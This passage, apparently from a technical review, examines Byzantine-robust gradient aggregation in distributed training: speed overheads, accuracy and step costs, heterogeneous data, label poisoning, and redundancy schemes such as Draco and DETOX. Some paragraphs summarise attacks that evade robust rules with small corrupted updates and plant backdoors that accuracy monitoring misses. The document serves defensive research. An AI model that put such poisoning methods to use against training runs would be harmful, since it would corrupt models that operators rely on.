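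The researchers also measured the share of running time spent on aggregation, which was 27% for Multi-Krum, 35% for the median and 52% for Bulyan. These shares don't fit the slowdowns well. If the rest of the step took as long as a whole step in ordinary TensorFlow, a 27% share would make each step 37% longer, and a 52% share would make it 108% longer. Ordinary TensorFlow also spends some time on averaging, which may explain part of the gap. The 52% is a share of Bulyan's own running time, so it doesn't measure how much slower Bulyan is than ordinary TensorFlow.

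Aggregation takes a smaller share of each training step when gradients take longer to compute, because its work depends on the number of workers and parameters, not on the arithmetic needed to produce each gradient. Damaskinos and colleagues checked this with ResNet-50, which has about 13 times as many parameters as their small network. Their chart axes run to 48 batches per second for the small network and 1.4 for ResNet-50, which suggests that a batch took roughly 30 times as long. If so, aggregation would have grown much less than the rest of the step. Multi-Krum and Bulyan scaled better on ResNet-50 as the researchers added workers, although this test used f = 1 and compared them with averaging inside AggregaThor, not with ordinary TensorFlow.

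On the small network, all the TensorFlow-based systems ran equally fast with up to six workers. With more workers, the robust rules were slower than the others, and Bulyan was the slowest, as expected for rules that compare every pair of gradients.

Setting a higher f made the robust rules faster. With 19 workers, Multi-Krum adds up the distances to 16 neighbours if f is 1, but only 13 if f is 4. Bulyan selects 15 gradients if f is 1 and nine if f is 4. But a higher f also discards more honest gradients, so it doesn't always shorten the whole run.

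### Garfield on CPUs and GPUs

Guerraoui and colleagues published a wider set of measurements in 2020, using their Garfield library. They trained six image models, from a digit classifier with 79,510 parameters to a VGG network with 129 million, and counted how many updates each system completed per second, again without attacks. They usually used 18 workers in TensorFlow and 10 in PyTorch, with f = 3 in both.

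The experiments compared four fault-tolerant designs with the plain framework. In the simplest, one trusted server applies a robust rule. The second has several servers, some of which may be Byzantine, and applies robust rules to both the workers' gradients and the servers' models. The third is peer-to-peer and has no servers. The fourth, a crash-tolerant system, has spare servers but only averages gradients.

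| Design | Extra time per update on CPUs | Extra time per update on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule, one trusted server | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Plain averaging, spare servers | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Robust rules, replicated servers | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| Robust rules, peer-to-peer | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |

An overhead of 492% means an update takes almost six times as long, and 1,135% means more than twelve times as long. Each range covers models of different sizes. The overhead grew with model size before levelling off, so the lowest figure, 5%, probably comes from one of the smallest models and is a poor guide to larger ones.

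Guerraoui and colleagues say the overhead was lower on GPUs because the GPU tests used fewer machines, which meant less communication, and because GPUs computed the robust rules faster.

The peer-to-peer design was slowest because every machine exchanges data with every other. Its communication time grew with the square of the number of machines, while plain PyTorch's grew linearly. It also aggregates twice per step, once for gradients and once for models, so aggregation took twice as long as with one trusted server.

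### A slow system that only averages

The design with spare servers never computes a robust rule, yet it was always slower than the robust design with one server. Overheads of several hundred percent can therefore arise without a robust rule. Here the extra time came from sending gradients to several servers. When Guerraoui and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CPUs, the averaging system spent 22% more time on communication than the robust single-server system.

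In that test, computing gradients took about 1.6 seconds per step in every design. Communication made up 75–86% of the overhead, and aggregation less than 11%. If aggregation's share was also below 11% for the other models, the robust rule would account for less than 8 percentage points of the 69% overhead and less than about 54 points of the 492%.

This 11% is a share of the extra time, while AggregaThor's 27% and 52% are shares of the total time. If a robust system took twice as long as the plain one and aggregation made up 11% of the extra time, aggregation would take 5.5% of the total.

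Even with one server, Garfield spends longer on communication than an ordinary parameter server because of how it moves the data. Each worker still sends one gradient and receives one model, but Garfield's TensorFlow version gives up the framework's fast communication system to isolate the machines from one another. Its messaging software also could not send data directly from a GPU's memory. An operator worried only about faulty chips could keep TensorFlow's own communication system and avoid much of the extra time.

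The experiment didn't include a run of Garfield with one server and plain averaging, which would match the control in AggregaThor's experiment. The spare-server system is an imperfect substitute because it sends more data. The breakdown for ResNet-50 is stronger evidence that communication caused most of the slowdown, but it covers only one model on CPUs.

### Protecting the servers as well

ByzSGD, the system described in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, also tolerates Byzantine servers. It aggregates gradients with minimum-diameter averaging. Its tests used up to 20 workers and six servers. Each machine ran TensorFlow on CPUs and had two 10-gigabit network connections.

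On the same small network used in the AggregaThor tests, ordinary TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, or around 354 seconds. Across larger models, the overhead measured in updates per second ranged from 24% to 176% for a synchronous version and from 28% to 220% for an asynchronous one.

The synchronous version assumes a limit on how long messages take, so a worker can fetch the model from one server and check it. In the asynchronous version, a worker has to fetch the model from many servers. The synchronous version completed up to 70% more updates per second, with the largest gains for large models, whose messages are bigger.

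ByzSGD's overheads are well below the 88–544% that Garfield's replicated servers added on similar CPUs. One likely reason is that ByzSGD's servers exchanged models once every 333 steps, while Garfield's exchanged them at every step. The systems also used different robust rules and communication software, so the gap can't be attributed to exchange frequency alone.

### The rules by themselves on a GPU

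Guerraoui and colleagues also timed the rules without training or a network, on a computer with two NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 Ti cards. The gradients were already in GPU memory. For 10 million parameters, averaging took about 8 milliseconds with fewer than 15 gradients, and beyond that its time grew in proportion to their number. The median's time stayed very close to that of averaging. The time for Multi-Krum and Bulyan grew with the square of the number of gradients, as expected from theory.

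The running time of minimum-diameter averaging also grew only quadratically, even though the rule can have a huge number of groups to check. With 17 gradients and f = 3, there are only 680 groups, so the test was too small to show the growth that makes the rule impractical for large n and f.

The timings include copying the result back to the computer's main memory, which is 40 megabytes for 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each. Copying adds the same amount of time to every rule, so the comparison understates the relative differences in how long their arithmetic takes.

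The median's good result required special programming. A GPU runs threads in groups, such as groups of 32, that all execute the same instruction at the same time. Ordinary median algorithms branch, meaning their next step depends on the last comparison, so threads in a group need different instructions and have to wait for one another. Garfield's code avoids most branches. It sorts three values by comparing each pair, recording each result as 0 or 1, and calculating the new positions from those numbers, so every thread does the same arithmetic whatever its data. The program combines many of these sorts to find the median.

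With PyTorch's own median function, the ranking changes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared it with Multi-Krum and with Multi-Bulyan, their combination of Multi-Krum and Bulyan, on the same model of graphics card. They generated random gradients for 7 to 39 workers and started the timer only when the GPU had no other work pending. For small numbers of workers, the rules that compare whole gradients were faster than the median:

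| Parameters | Multi-Krum beats the median with up to | Multi-Bulyan beats the median with up to |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 workers | 9 workers |
| 1 million | 15 workers | 13 workers |
| 10 million | 17 workers | 15 workers |

With 17 workers, Multi-Krum needs 408 operations per parameter for the distances alone, far more than a median should need. But these are additions and multiplications that a GPU can do in parallel without branching. Multi-Bulyan does compute medians, but over a smaller set of gradients. It could not run with 24 or more workers because the GPU's fast shared memory was too small.

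El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that their rules would usually be faster than the median, since servers already struggle with as few as eight workers and most deployments have fewer than 20. Assuming so few workers was reasonable for a single parameter server of the time, but it fits poorly with current runs on thousands of GPUs, where an all-reduce removes the server bottleneck and the number of workers can be far larger. Their timings also leave out averaging, so they don't measure how much slower either rule is than the default.

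### Why the figures differ so much

The AggregaThor and Garfield tests both included a network with about 1.75 million parameters, and they ran on similar Intel processors with nearly the same number of workers. AggregaThor's overhead with Multi-Krum was 19%, while Garfield's on CPUs was at least 69%. But when Guerraoui and colleagues ran both systems on that network, Garfield with one server processed more batches per second than AggregaThor.

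Overhead is measured against plain TensorFlow, so a faster system can have a larger overhead if plain TensorFlow has sped up even more. Garfield used a much newer version of TensorFlow than AggregaThor did. If the two overheads measured the same quantity under the same conditions, plain TensorFlow would have had to become at least 1.4 times as fast between the two tests.

These figures, however, measure two different quantities. AggregaThor's 19% and ByzSGD's 32% are increases in the time needed to reach a given accuracy, which depends on both how long each step takes and how much the model learns from it. Garfield's ranges are based on updates per second, regardless of how much the model learns from each update. A rule that computes quickly but returns a noisy gradient would look good by that measure, even if training needed many more steps.

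The slowdown also depends on network speed, because a faster network reduces communication overhead but makes slow aggregation more noticeable. In the AggregaThor tests, the server had to receive 19 gradients of 7 megabytes each at every step, which takes at least 0.11 seconds over a 10-gigabit connection, or 0.011 seconds over a 100-gigabit one. If computing a robust rule takes 0.1 seconds, that is about as long as receiving the gradients on the slower network and nine times as long on the faster one.

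Model size affects computation and communication differently. In Garfield, the overhead rose with size among the smaller models because the robust rule took longer to compute. Among the larger models, communication dominated and the percentage overhead stayed roughly constant. In AggregaThor, aggregation mattered less for ResNet-50 because computing the gradients took much longer. These results are compatible because the robust rule can take up a smaller share of a large model's training time while communication still adds a lot of time.

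The choice of f affected AggregaThor's speed but made almost no difference to Garfield's. Garfield spent so much of each step on communication that computing a few more or fewer distances hardly changed the total. As workers were added, Garfield's percentage overhead stayed roughly constant, except in the peer-to-peer design, while AggregaThor fell further behind TensorFlow.

### Newer GPUs and language models

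Later studies used better hardware, but mostly for small image models. In *Flag Aggregator*, Almasi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) tested robust rules in PyTorch on four computers with NVIDIA V100 GPUs and 100-gigabit connections. Their rule finds a few directions that most of the gradients share and keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along them. This takes more computation per step than the other rules, but in a test where three of 15 workers sent random gradients, training with it reached a given accuracy in a comparable time.

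Five of those workers shared each computer, which had only one GPU, so computing gradients would have taken longer than with a GPU per worker. Aggregation would therefore have taken a smaller share of the training time. Almasi and colleagues compared their rule only with other robust rules, including the median, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, so their results don't show how much slower it is than averaging.

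*SpectralKrum* (2025) compares the computing time of several rules for federated learning on identical hardware. Krum took about 7.1 milliseconds per round, and the coordinate-wise and geometric medians took significantly longer. This agrees with the tests of PyTorch's median on the GTX 1080 Ti, but not with the results for Garfield's branch-free version. Timing the actual code is a better way to choose a fast rule than counting operations.

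Other recent work focuses on accuracy under attack. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) tested centered clipping, the median, Multi-Krum and the geometric median on NVIDIA A100 GPUs, but with small models for digits and CIFAR-10 images. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library that makes it easier to simulate attacks and robust rules with PyTorch. Simulations work well for comparing accuracy, but they leave out network communication, which caused most of the overhead in Garfield.

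None of these studies compares a robust rule with an optimised all-reduce while training a large language model on current GPUs, and possibly nobody has published such a comparison. The closest is probably Gorbunov and colleagues' 2021 test of a sliced all-reduce with the language model ALBERT-large. Each step took almost half a minute, so even a slow rule would have slowed training only modestly.

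Ordinary training keeps getting faster. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (November 2026) describes a way of dividing models among GPUs that achieved 1.05 to 1.55 times the throughput of an existing sharded system on 256 to 1,024 GPUs. If a robust system took 19% longer than the older baseline and gained nothing from such an improvement, it would take 84% longer than a baseline 1.55 times as fast. Building a robust rule into the faster system might keep the overhead low, but it would require more engineering.

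The measured slowdown can depend more on the choice of baseline than on the choice of rule. *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) describes a system that lets groups of GPUs train separately and combines their results only every few steps. In tests training Llama 3.1 8B on 512 GPUs, it processed a mini-batch up to 8.3 times as fast as FSDP, which divides the model among all the GPUs, but at most 1.27 times as fast as HSDP, which divides it within smaller groups. Both baselines are common ways of training large models, so a robust system could look excellent or mediocre depending on which one its developers chose.

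Moving data can also take far longer than averaging it in federated systems that run on rented cloud computers. In *Shard the Gradient, Scale the Model* (2026), cloud functions averaged 20 updates for each of several models, the largest being GPT-2 Large. Reading the updates from storage took 91–99% of the aggregation time. For GPT-2 Large, reading took 255 seconds, while averaging took at most 2.9 seconds.

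A robust rule might add significant time there. For 20 updates, computing all the distances takes 28.5 times as many operations as averaging. If the running time grew by the same factor, it would rise from 2.9 seconds to 83, making aggregation about 31% longer. Actual code could be faster or slower than this estimate, as the GPU tests show.

### An estimate for a language model

The earlier example of 64 GPUs in eight servers, training a model with 8 billion parameters, gives a rough idea of the overhead in a modern data centre. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so if each GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step, it performs about 790 trillion operations per step. At 400 trillion operations per second, a plausible speed for a recent GPU, each step takes about 2 seconds of computation.

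If each GPU has a network connection of 50 gigabytes per second, averaging takes 0.07 seconds to exchange data between servers. A median with one slice per machine takes 0.32 seconds, because it can't add up the gradients within each server first. PyTorch normally overlaps most of an all-reduce with computation. Compared with a step whose all-reduce is fully overlapped, a step using the median would take about 16% longer if none of its exchange overlapped with computation, while the network would add no time if all of it did.

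Computing Krum's distances would take about 95 extra operations per parameter on each GPU, compared with about 98,000 for the gradient. GPUs perform these operations more slowly than the large matrix multiplications in training, so their share of the time would be higher than 0.1%, but probably still small. But Krum's exchange of gradients is harder to overlap with computation, because Krum can't choose a gradient until it has every worker's in full.

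These estimates leave out the time to sort values for the median, the memory for 64 versions of each slice, and any checks on the machines that aggregate. They also depend heavily on network speed. With connections a tenth as fast, the median's exchange would take about 3.2 seconds, longer than the computation, and the step would be at least 60% longer even with perfect overlap. An all-reduce would take only 0.7 seconds and could still run entirely during the computation.

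## What does robustness cost in training steps and accuracy?

A robust rule uses the workers' gradients less efficiently than the mean does, so its output is noisier and training may need more steps. With large mini-batches, the difference can be too small to notice. Some rules are also biased towards the most common kind of gradient, and adding steps or workers won't correct this. In experiments by Guerraoui and colleagues, robust rules lost up to 10% of final accuracy without any attack. The protection is also incomplete, since several rules let small corrupted updates through, and the plain mean sometimes works better when labels are false.

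### Noise when every worker is honest

Suppose 19 honest workers send gradients with variance σ² and the operator has set f to 4. The mean has variance σ²/19. Krum returns a single worker's gradient, so its variance is about σ², or 19 times the mean's. Multi-Krum can average up to n − f − 2 = 13 gradients, which gives σ²/13, or 1.46 times the mean's variance.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues count multi-Bulyan as averaging n − 2f − 2 = 9 gradients, which gives 2.11 times the mean's variance. With these settings, their procedure computes nine averages, the first of 13 gradients and the last of five, and keeps one of the nine values for each parameter. The number of gradients behind each value therefore varies, and nine is typical.

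All 19 workers' values help determine which one is the median, so you can't judge its noise by counting the gradients it keeps. Damaskinos and colleagues write that the median uses only one gradient, which would make it as noisy as Krum. If the values follow a normal distribution, the median's variance is about 1.53 times the mean's with 19 workers and 1.57 times with very many. The trimmed mean drops four values from each end and averages the other 11, yet its variance is only about 1.15 times the mean's.

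### From noise to training steps

Two papers that share several authors give different formulas for the resulting slowdown. Both express it as the number of steps plain averaging needs divided by the number the robust rule needs, so 1 means no slowdown and lower values mean more steps. For a rule that averages m of n gradients, El-Mhamdi and colleagues give m/n, while Damaskinos and colleagues give √(m/n). With 13 of 19 gradients, the first formula gives 0.68, or 46% more steps, and the second gives 0.83, or 21% more.

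The formula √(m/n) is best understood as comparing errors after the same number of steps, and m/n as comparing the steps needed to reach the same error. In the usual analysis of SGD, the error due to noise after T steps is roughly proportional to σ/√(mT), so two runs of equal length have errors that differ by a factor of √(m/n). To reach the same error, both runs need the same value of mT, so the run that uses fewer gradients per step needs n/m times as many steps. Both papers say they are comparing numbers of steps, so m/n is the better formula.

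It still overstates the cost when noise isn't what limits progress. The formula by McCandlish and colleagues for the progress made in one step gives a rough idea of how much. If a rule multiplies the variance by v, it has the same effect as dividing the batch size by v, so the number of steps grows by a factor of

(1 + v · B_noise/B) / (1 + B_noise/B).

The table applies this to 19 honest workers with f = 4. The small batch is a tenth of the noise scale B_noise, and the large batch is ten times B_noise.

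| Rule | Variance relative to the mean | Steps with a small batch | Steps with a large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Median | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| Multi-Bulyan | 2.11 | 2.01 | 1.10 |
| Krum | 19 | 17.4 | 2.6 |

With a large batch, every rule except Krum needs at most 10% more steps. The increase is also smaller when f is small compared with n. With 1,000 workers and f = 10, multi-Bulyan's count m is 978 gradients, so even the m/n formula predicts only about 2% more steps.

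Extra variance in the gradients can occasionally help training instead of slowing it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a somewhat wrong gradient may push a model out of a poor local minimum, a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but still high.

### Why small mini-batches defeated the median

Damaskinos and colleagues repeated their attack-free test with mini-batches of 20 images instead of 250. The median had done about as well as averaging with the larger batches, but with the smaller ones it never reached the accuracy of ordinary TensorFlow, although Multi-Krum and Bulyan did.

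They attribute the general slowdown of robust rules to higher variance. The median's failure is more likely due to bias, because Multi-Krum's variance is nearly as high and it succeeded with the same small mini-batches.

Suppose one parameter matters only for a feature found in 2% of images. Its gradient is 1 for those images and 0 for all others, so the true average is 0.02. If each worker uses a mini-batch of 20, about two thirds of workers have no such image and send 0. The median is then usually 0, and the model hardly learns the feature. With a mini-batch of 250, a typical worker has five such images and sends 5/250 = 0.02, so the median is close to the true average.

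*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), which introduced centered clipping, proved that this bias can persist however many workers there are. It gives simple problems that ordinary SGD solves but on which the median, the geometric median and Krum never reach the best solution, even if every worker is honest. In one example, the gradient noise follows a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, so the median across workers converges to about 1.26, rather than 1.5, as workers are added.

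Another experiment used an unbalanced version of MNIST. One class made up half of the data, a second made up a quarter, and the others were rarer still. All workers drew from the same data, and none was Byzantine. Gradients from images of the same class resemble one another, so the robust aggregation rules kept selecting gradients from the two most common classes. The models learned only those two of the ten classes.

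Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large mini-batches, where the noise is close to a normal distribution. They warn against using either method on unbalanced data or language tasks, where extreme gradients are more common. Language models have to learn many rare words and facts, so the good results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to them.

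### Accuracy losses in Garfield

Guerraoui and colleagues compared final accuracy in two experiments without attacks. In the first, which trained the small CifarNet model on CPUs, all versions of Garfield reached about the same accuracy as ordinary TensorFlow. The robust versions needed less than 1% more steps than the crash-tolerant version, which averages gradients.

In the second experiment, they trained ResNet-50 on GPUs with PyTorch, also on CIFAR-10. The robust systems' final accuracy was up to 10% lower than ordinary PyTorch's. The crash-tolerant system lost no accuracy, so having several servers didn't cause the loss by itself.

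The robust rule probably caused only part of the loss. The largest loss occurred in a peer-to-peer system that didn't wait for every machine, so it sometimes aggregated outdated gradients and models. In some of the robust systems, the servers' models also drifted apart. The 10% is therefore a poor estimate of what one trusted server with a robust rule would lose.

The second experiment also used demanding settings. With 10 workers and f = 3, Multi-Krum can safely average only five gradients. An operator who expected one faulty worker could set f to 1 and average seven.

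### Heterogeneous data

When workers have different data, an unusual gradient may contain information that no other worker has. Suppose ten hospitals train a model together and only one of them treats children. For a parameter that matters mainly for children, that hospital sends a gradient of 1 and the other nine send 0. The server should use 0.1 if all ten are honest and 0 if the children's hospital is corrupted, but it receives the same numbers in both cases. The median is 0 either way, so using it discards the children's hospital's gradient even when that gradient is honest.

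Larger mini-batches don't help here, because the hospital's gradient differs for a real reason, not by chance. Wide variation among honest updates can also make a malicious update look normal, as Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*

Ruan and colleagues calculated how much error this ambiguity leaves. They describe the differences between honest workers with two numbers, G and B. If Qᵢ is worker i's loss and Q is the average loss of the honest workers, they assume that

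the average of ‖∇Qᵢ(x) − ∇Q(x)‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇Q(x)‖².

G limits how much the workers still disagree when the overall gradient is zero, meaning that each would prefer a different model. B allows the disagreement to grow with the overall gradient. For a rule with robustness factor κ, which limits its error relative to the spread of the honest updates, training with plain SGD can leave an average squared gradient on the order of

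κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²).

More training steps don't reduce this error. Ruan and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, closing a gap left by earlier ones, so a better analysis could improve the result only by a constant factor.

For 19 workers and f = 4, the lowest possible κ is 4/11, or about 0.36. The worst-case error is then on the order of 0.36(σ² + G²) when B is 0 and 0.57(σ² + G²) when B is 1. As B approaches 1.66, the denominator approaches zero and the error bound grows without limit. A particular training run may do much better than these worst cases.

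Differences between workers' data don't cause a permanent error if the model can fit all the data at once, as a large model may be able to. Every worker's gradient is then zero at the same solution, so G is 0. The only remaining error comes from noise, and it can be removed.

### Averaging over time

With local momentum, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one:

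mᵢ = β · (previous mᵢ) + (1 − β) · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is worker i's new gradient, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly old gradients fade. Averaging over many steps reduces the noise, so honest workers' messages become more alike. Ruan and colleagues proved that this removes σ² from the lasting error, leaving κG²/(1 − κB²). Averaging doesn't make training converge faster, and it can't remove the G² term, because the children's hospital differs from the others in the same way at every step.

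According to Dahan and Levy (2024), in *Fault Tolerant ML*, a worker using the method of Karimireddy and colleagues should average over roughly the last √T gradients in a run of T steps, which cuts the variance by a factor of about √T. In a run of 10,000 steps, the worker would average about 100 gradients and reduce the variance about a hundredfold.

Each worker has to apply momentum locally, before aggregation. Many ordinary optimisers, including AdamW, apply it globally, to the combined gradient, after a robust rule would already have processed the noisy inputs. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) cites earlier research finding that global momentum doesn't give the protection that local momentum does.

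For a model with 8 billion parameters, local momentum requires every worker to store a 32 GB running average, at 4 bytes per value. Sharded training normally reduces memory use by splitting one shared average among the machines, but here every worker has a different average. If 64 machines each handled one slice of the parameters, each would store 64 workers' averages for 125 million parameters, which is also 32 GB.

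Robust aggregation also requires tuning. Dahan and Levy point out that the right values for β and the learning rate depend on the amount of noise, the fraction of Byzantine workers and the strength of the aggregation rule, which an operator may not know. They propose a method with two kinds of momentum whose learning rate depends only on how smoothly the loss changes. Their guarantee covers convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global one, but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

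### Corrupted updates within the honest spread

Robust rules work best against values that stand out, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can succeed with small changes, within the normal variation among honest workers. These changes got past every defence tested in the paper. With 20% of workers corrupted, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model fell by 50%. The attacker didn't need to know the other workers' data. The attack could also plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on chosen inputs. The backdoor didn't reduce the model's accuracy, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed it.

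Small changes can do this much damage because they add up. Suppose the combined gradient has random noise of size 1 in some parameter, and corrupted workers shift it by 0.1 in the same direction at every step. In one step, the shift is hard to distinguish from the noise. Over 10,000 steps, the noise partly cancels and typically adds up to about √10,000 = 100, while the shifts add up to 1,000.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule without memory can fully prevent this. A rule without memory uses only the current step's gradients, as the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median do. If a fraction δ of the workers is corrupted, there are problems on which any such rule leaves an excess loss of at least the order of δσ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, so the bound is larger for flatter minima.

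This is consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that training with Krum converges, because their proof requires the noise to shrink along with the true gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues allow the noise to stay the same size throughout training, which is often more realistic with a fixed mini-batch size.

Local momentum restores the guarantee. It shrinks the random differences between honest workers but not a shift that a corrupted worker repeats at every step, so the shift becomes easier to detect. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum converges under any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness, assuming that all workers draw from the same data. Without momentum, all the robust rules in their CIFAR-10 test, including centered clipping, lost substantial accuracy under the attack by Baruch and colleagues.

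The proof also requires the same workers to be corrupted throughout training. If a different group could be corrupted at each step, nothing could be learned about a worker's current message from its history, and the lower bound would apply to every method. Keeping a history is straightforward in a data centre, where the same machines take part in every step. It is harder in federated learning with a large pool of phones, since each phone may take part only a few times.

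Even with momentum, the protection has limits. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* redesigned two known attacks to get around centered clipping by exploiting the previous combined update, which the rule uses as its reference point. A guarantee of eventual convergence evidently doesn't ensure good accuracy against an attacker who has studied the rule.

### When the plain mean does better

Most guarantees assume that a corrupted worker may send anything. A worker with false labels in its training data is less dangerous, because it still runs the normal program and can send only gradients computed from that data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that in this case the mean can have a smaller error bound than several robust rules.

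If a fraction δ of the workers have false labels, the mean of all the gradients differs from the honest workers' average by δ times the difference between the poisoned and honest averages. If no poisoned gradient is farther than A from the honest average, the mean's squared error is at most δ²A². A robust rule's error depends instead on ξ, the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest average.

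The mean therefore has the advantage when honest workers differ from one another (ξ) about as much as poisoned workers differ from them (A). For softmax regression, a simple classifier, Peng and colleagues proved that A is bounded and at most of the same order as ξ when each worker has images of only one class. They then obtained the following bounds, where FABA is a rule that repeatedly removes the gradient farthest from the mean.

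| Rule | Order of the lasting error | Relative to the mean, 10% poisoned | Relative to the mean, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 2.0 | 100 |
| Centered clipping | δξ² | 10 | 3.3 |

No method that treats all workers alike can do better than the order of δ²ξ² here, so the mean is optimal up to a constant factor. The ratios in the last two columns leave out constant factors and, for the trimmed mean, a factor in the paper's proof that can be as large as the number of honest workers. The table therefore compares guarantees and doesn't predict how the rules will rank in practice.

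Peng and colleagues tested ten workers, one of which had false labels, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one version of the attack, the poisoned worker changed each label b to 9 − b. In the other, it chose whichever label the current model considered least likely. All workers used local momentum. The results depended on how the researchers divided the data:

- **Randomly divided data:** Most rules came close to the accuracy of a run without an attack. On MNIST with softmax regression, the mean was noticeably worse than the robust rules.
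- **Moderately different data:** FABA and LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, did best with softmax regression. With a neural network on CIFAR-10, the mean did as well as they did, while the trimmed mean and centered clipping were worse.
- **One class per worker:** The mean was the most accurate in every test. With neural networks, the trimmed mean failed altogether.

No rule matched the attack-free run in the last case. One likely reason is that the poisoned worker had all the training images of one class, so no honest worker could teach the model that class correctly.

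In a further test on MNIST, the researchers varied how uneven the data was and what share of the poisoned worker's labels were false. With the most uneven data, the mean was best whether that share was 0% or 100%. With slightly less uneven data, the mean was best up to 80%, but a robust rule was best at 100%.

Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when the data are very heterogeneous, or when the false labels cause no more disturbance than the normal differences between workers. This advice applies only if the poisoned worker follows the normal procedure. If it could send any gradient, A would have no limit, and one worker could again control the average.

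### Improving the rules that already exist

Fang and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to keep inventing rules. Newer ones often fall to newer attacks, or need a clean dataset on the server, which is hard to obtain when the training data are private. Their system, FoundationFL, keeps the median or the trimmed mean but adds artificial updates to make the set less varied:

1. For each parameter, the server records the largest and smallest values it received.
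2. It measures how far each worker's update is from the list of largest values and from the list of smallest values, and takes the shorter distance as the worker's score.
3. It selects the update with the highest score, which is the one farthest from both extremes.
4. It adds several copies of that update to the originals and applies the median or trimmed mean to the whole set.

In tests with six datasets and 12 attacks, FoundationFL did significantly better than existing robust methods. Fang and colleagues proved that it converges under certain assumptions. But its copies of one worker's update give that worker extra influence, which is risky if that worker's data are unusual.

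The selection can also make the result less accurate. In the earlier example, seven workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −50, and the honest average is 1.07. The extremes are 1.4 and −50, so the value farthest from both is 0.8. Adding five copies of 0.8 lowers the median from 1.0 to 0.8, farther from the honest average. Making the updates more alike therefore doesn't always improve accuracy. The example is artificial because it has only one parameter, while distances in a real model combine millions.

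Dahan and Levy also build on existing rules, but they use the robust result only as a reference point. The server leaves out the updates farthest from it, as many as it expects to be corrupted, and averages the rest. With the median as the reference point, the same seven values give 1.07, exactly the average of the honest values. This recovers much of the precision that the median loses by itself. The guarantees of rules such as the median and Krum barely improve when few workers are corrupted, but with this method the error falls roughly in proportion to the corrupted fraction. The method can still discard an honest worker's update if that worker's data are very unusual.

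## Can robustness be made cheaper?

Researchers have found several ways to speed up robust training or reduce its traffic. They measured most of the gains against other robust methods, so a system that trains three times as fast as one of those may still be slower than plain averaging. Sign voting sends less data than averaging, but it fails against some simple attacks. Letting the network drop packets can also save time, but this doesn't require a robust rule.

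### Computing every gradient several times

Draco, a system from 2018, tolerates up to f corrupted workers by having 2f + 1 workers compute each gradient. In its simplest form, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1 and gives each group one portion of the batch. Honest members of a group send identical gradients, so the correct gradient always gets at least f + 1 votes. The server averages the winning gradients, which gives exactly the average that honest machines would have produced, so even small malicious changes have no effect. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy note that no method can guarantee exact recovery with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient.

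Draco needs nine copies of every gradient to tolerate four corrupted workers. In the AggregaThor tests, Damaskinos and colleagues found that Draco reached the same final accuracy as the TensorFlow-based systems, but its throughput was at least ten times lower. Repeated computation doesn't fully explain the gap, because tolerating four corrupted workers instead of one triples the number of copies, yet it hardly changed Draco's throughput. Draco also has to encode and decode gradients, which can take several times as long as ordinary training, and it ran on PyTorch while the other systems ran on TensorFlow.

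Even a perfectly efficient version would make training a large language model much slower. In the earlier example of 64 GPUs and 8 billion parameters, computing each gradient three times, which is enough for f = 1, would raise the computing time from about 2 seconds per step to about 6. A median would lengthen the step by at most about 16%.

### Less redundancy, plus a robust rule

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019), in *DETOX*, proposed using fewer copies and accepting that some corrupted gradients will win their vote. Their system works in three stages:

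1. Small groups of workers compute the same gradient, and the server takes a majority vote in each group.
2. The server divides the winning gradients into larger groups and combines each group, for example by averaging.
3. It combines those results, for example with a median.

The DETOX experiments used 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, in groups of three that each chose a gradient by majority vote. With random grouping, a corrupted gradient wins an average of 0.43 of the 15 votes, or about 3%, whereas 11% of the original gradients are corrupted. DETOX also reduces the number of comparisons. Multi-Krum normally compares 990 pairs of gradients for 45 workers, but DETOX ran it separately on groups of seven and eight winning gradients, which takes 49 comparisons in total.

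Each worker processed 96 images per step instead of 32, but steps were still up to three times as fast as with the same robust rules alone because the server saved so much time. Communication time also fell because the workers finished at more varied times, which reduced congestion. With the median as the robust rule, a ResNet-18 image model reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a fifth of the time. Rajput and colleagues didn't compare these times with those of plain averaging. The gain depends on aggregation being slow, so it would probably disappear on a large model whose gradients take far longer to compute than to combine.

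Protection improved as well. Under the small-change attack by Baruch and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 44% accuracy with the median alone and 86% with DETOX.

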